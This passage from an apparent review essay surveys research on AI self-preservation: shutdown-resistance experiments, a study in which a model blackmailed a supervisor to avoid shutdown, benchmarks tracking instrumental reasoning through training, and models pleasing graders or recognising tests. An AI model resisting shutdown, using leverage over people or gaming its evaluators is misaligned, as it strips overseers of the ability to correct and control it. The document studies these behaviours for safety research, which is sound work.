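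Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause in a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This model had to submit its answers at the end, so shutdown would prevent it from finishing. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes under each condition and counted anything other than an immediate call for the next problem as non-compliance, even if the model was only saving its results first.

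| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| The user says that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

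OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 samples each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. A Palisade researcher has since agreed that task completion is a large part of the cause, and said that Palisade never claimed the models had a general desire to survive. The two groups still disagree about how far a clearer prompt removes the problem. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

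Resisting shutdown to finish a task is compatible with instrumental convergence. A commenter on the DeepMind study argued that this is exactly what the theory describes, and that a model that reasoned further would find that staying on helps with many other tasks too. In reply, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished two claims. The narrow claim is that a model resists because shutdown would stop this task in this situation. The general claim is that training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself across situations. The experiments support the narrow claim and give little evidence about the general one.

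The swap proof needs only the narrow version, because line 1 only requires an agent to compare outcomes under its present goal. The experiments gave each model one kind of task, which a shutdown interrupted. They therefore show that a goal that favours survival can lead to resistance, but not how many of the goals a model might receive favour survival. A closer test would give the same model a wide range of goals, including some that shutdown serves, and compare its choices with what each goal favours.

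The results also show how much the model's goal depends on the wording of the prompt. In the three-outcome example, the first prompt gives the fruit a utility of 10 but leaves the model to infer the utility of shutdown. Adding a sentence about precedence supplies that value. This is encouraging as long as developers know which conflicts to mention, but the commenter worried that they would have to name each unwanted behaviour separately.

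### Blackmail and replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" used higher stakes. In its most famous scenario, Claude 4 could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The study covered 16 models from several developers.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence for self-preservation consistent but weak. The study's scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to keep its goal, so a model might have treated blackmail as the solution to a set problem. Some models justified their actions by their value to the company, not by any interest of their own. The review adds that the study tested only acute crises, not slower strategies such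 as gathering resources or hiding abilities. The study's researchers thought their artificial setting might understate how often such behaviour would occur in reality.

Task completion is a harder explanation to apply to the study's finding that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict between their goal and the company's. According to the forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, this hinted at an instinct for self-preservation, and explicit safety warnings did not reliably stop the behaviour. The post still favours unclear instructions as the explanation, since models comply in simple scenarios without a goal conflict. The models may also have been role-playing, since their training data includes many stories in which an AI discovers both a plot against it and its enemy's secret, and blackmail is the obvious next event in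 such a story. Under either explanation, the scenario does not isolate the incentive that the theorems describe.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better-controlled design. A model sees benchmark results for an old system and a better new one, and has to say whether to replace the old one. It answers once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, and in a further version it answers as a neutral judge. The benchmark results stay the same, so they can't explain any change in the answer between roles. This separates bias from judgement, but the model is still playing a role assigned by the prompt.

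### How rates change with training

Experiments with a single scenario cannot show whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. Earlier questionnaires suggested that it might. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites 2023 work in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more RLHF. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built the benchmark InstrumentalEval to compare models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences. Its 76 tasks invite a model to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack computers or deceive people.

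Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. It is an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. The model was first fine-tuned on example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

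| Stage | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The final model stopped giving such responses on 13 tasks and started on three, compared with the fine-tuned model. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model also fell between the same two stages, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. In this case, therefore, much of the rise followed preference training, and a longer run of reinforcement learning reversed it.

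There are several reasons for caution. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The paper gives different p-values for the final drop in its abstract (0.015 and 0.03) and its main text (0.009 and 0.02), though all are below the usual threshold of 0.05. It also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models' responses often get longer as training goes on, so some later ones may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

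If the pattern is real, neither simple account easily explains it. Rewards for correct mathematics and working code changed how the model wrote about shutdown, which the training-compatible goal set does not predict. The changes did not appear random, but they were also not the steady increase in instrumental behaviour one might expect if more optimisation brought a model closer to the theorems' ideal agent. However, the benchmark scores written reasoning, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that such reasoning does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

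Prompts change the same score even more than training does. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-30B Instruct showed instrumental behaviour at a rate of 81.7 per cent when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and 2.8 per cent when one discouraged it. A single rate therefore describes the model together with its prompt. According to the paper, this is also a security problem, because if developers can suppress such behaviour with a short prompt, an attacker can restore it the same way.

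Everyday tasks produce much lower rates. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models simulated system-administration work and found power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of tasks, before correcting for errors by the language model that judged them. The test easily detected the behaviour when researchers told models to pursue instrumental goals, so missed cases alone don't explain the low figure. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes what models can do from what they tend to choose, and argues for measuring the second in realistic tasks. It labels behaviour by the state in which the model leaves the task, which avoids disagreements between judges. It also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

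Low rates on ordinary tasks are compatible with the theorems, because few of these tasks put an agent's survival or access at stake. But they count against the prediction that a competent agent with almost any task will seek power whenever it has the means. A rate of 1.82 per cent would still mean many incidents across millions of tasks.

### Shaping the learned goal

Proposals that act on the learned goal try to make a trained agent reliably favour shutdown when people ask for it. The most direct proposal is to cover more situations in training. In Krakovna and Kramar's framework, this moves states from the unvisited group to the visited group, so fewer swaps are possible. The effect should be greater in practice than in the framework, because a model that has complied with many kinds of shutdown request will probably comply with similar ones. Thorstad calls proposals to include ample experience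 of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks in training "well-taken".

Developers normally correct a misgeneralised goal by adding training cases where it leads to different behaviour from the intended one, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle. This helps least against a model that pursues the grader's approval, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns full reward in the new cases too. Højmark and colleagues conclude that training may only update such a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and where. More reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, as it did over the o3 run.

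Character training tries to give a model stable dispositions, and constitution training does so through a written list of principles. Either could help with the problem of unfamiliar outcomes. A model that has learned to accept correction from the people responsible for it would do so with a hundred new fruits as readily as with two. Its mistakes would be all-or-nothing, in the sense used earlier, and the size of the world would matter much less. But it is hard to confirm that the model has learned this disposition rather than a similar one, such as sounding cooperative when asked about shutdown.

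An experiment that trained an undesirable disposition towards shutdown provides evidence that such dispositions can spread beyond the training examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on single answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, when asked whether it was alive, the model was trained to say that it was not alive biologically and then explain what would be lost if it were shut down. An auditing model then talked to it for up to eight turns about shutdown, migration or replacement. In one conversation, the fine-tuned model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. It argued for its own continuation strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it did not refuse or deceive anyone.

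The same method might teach acceptance, and the result suggests that developers should check ordinary training data for answers that accidentally teach the opposite. But whether a model argues in a conversation is a much weaker test of acceptance than whether it gives up a half-finished task. The disposition would also have to survive later training. OLMo's scores rose and fell between stages, so the result of a check made after character training may no longer hold after another thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

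Inspecting a model's internals could in principle reveal a goal that its behaviour hides. The model's written reasoning is not enough to reveal such a goal. In targeted tests, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent. Some models also recognised the tests and chose the answer they expected the evaluators to want. Reading the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, does not rely on the model's written account of itself.

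Researchers can also try to change those activations. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* does this in a very small model that chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The aim is to move the model's choices towards STOP without affecting its answers to other questions. The paper cautions that a preference for KEEP does not show that the model has a goal of self-preservation. By the same reasoning, a preference for STOP would not show that it lacks one.

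The shutdown experiments point to a further limit on inspection. If a model resists shutdown only because it works out, during a particular task, that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, an inspector may find no lasting goal of survival. The stored goal could be as ordinary as submitting the answers to some maths problems. Inspectors would then have to monitor the agent while it works and catch the step at which it decides to keep itself running.
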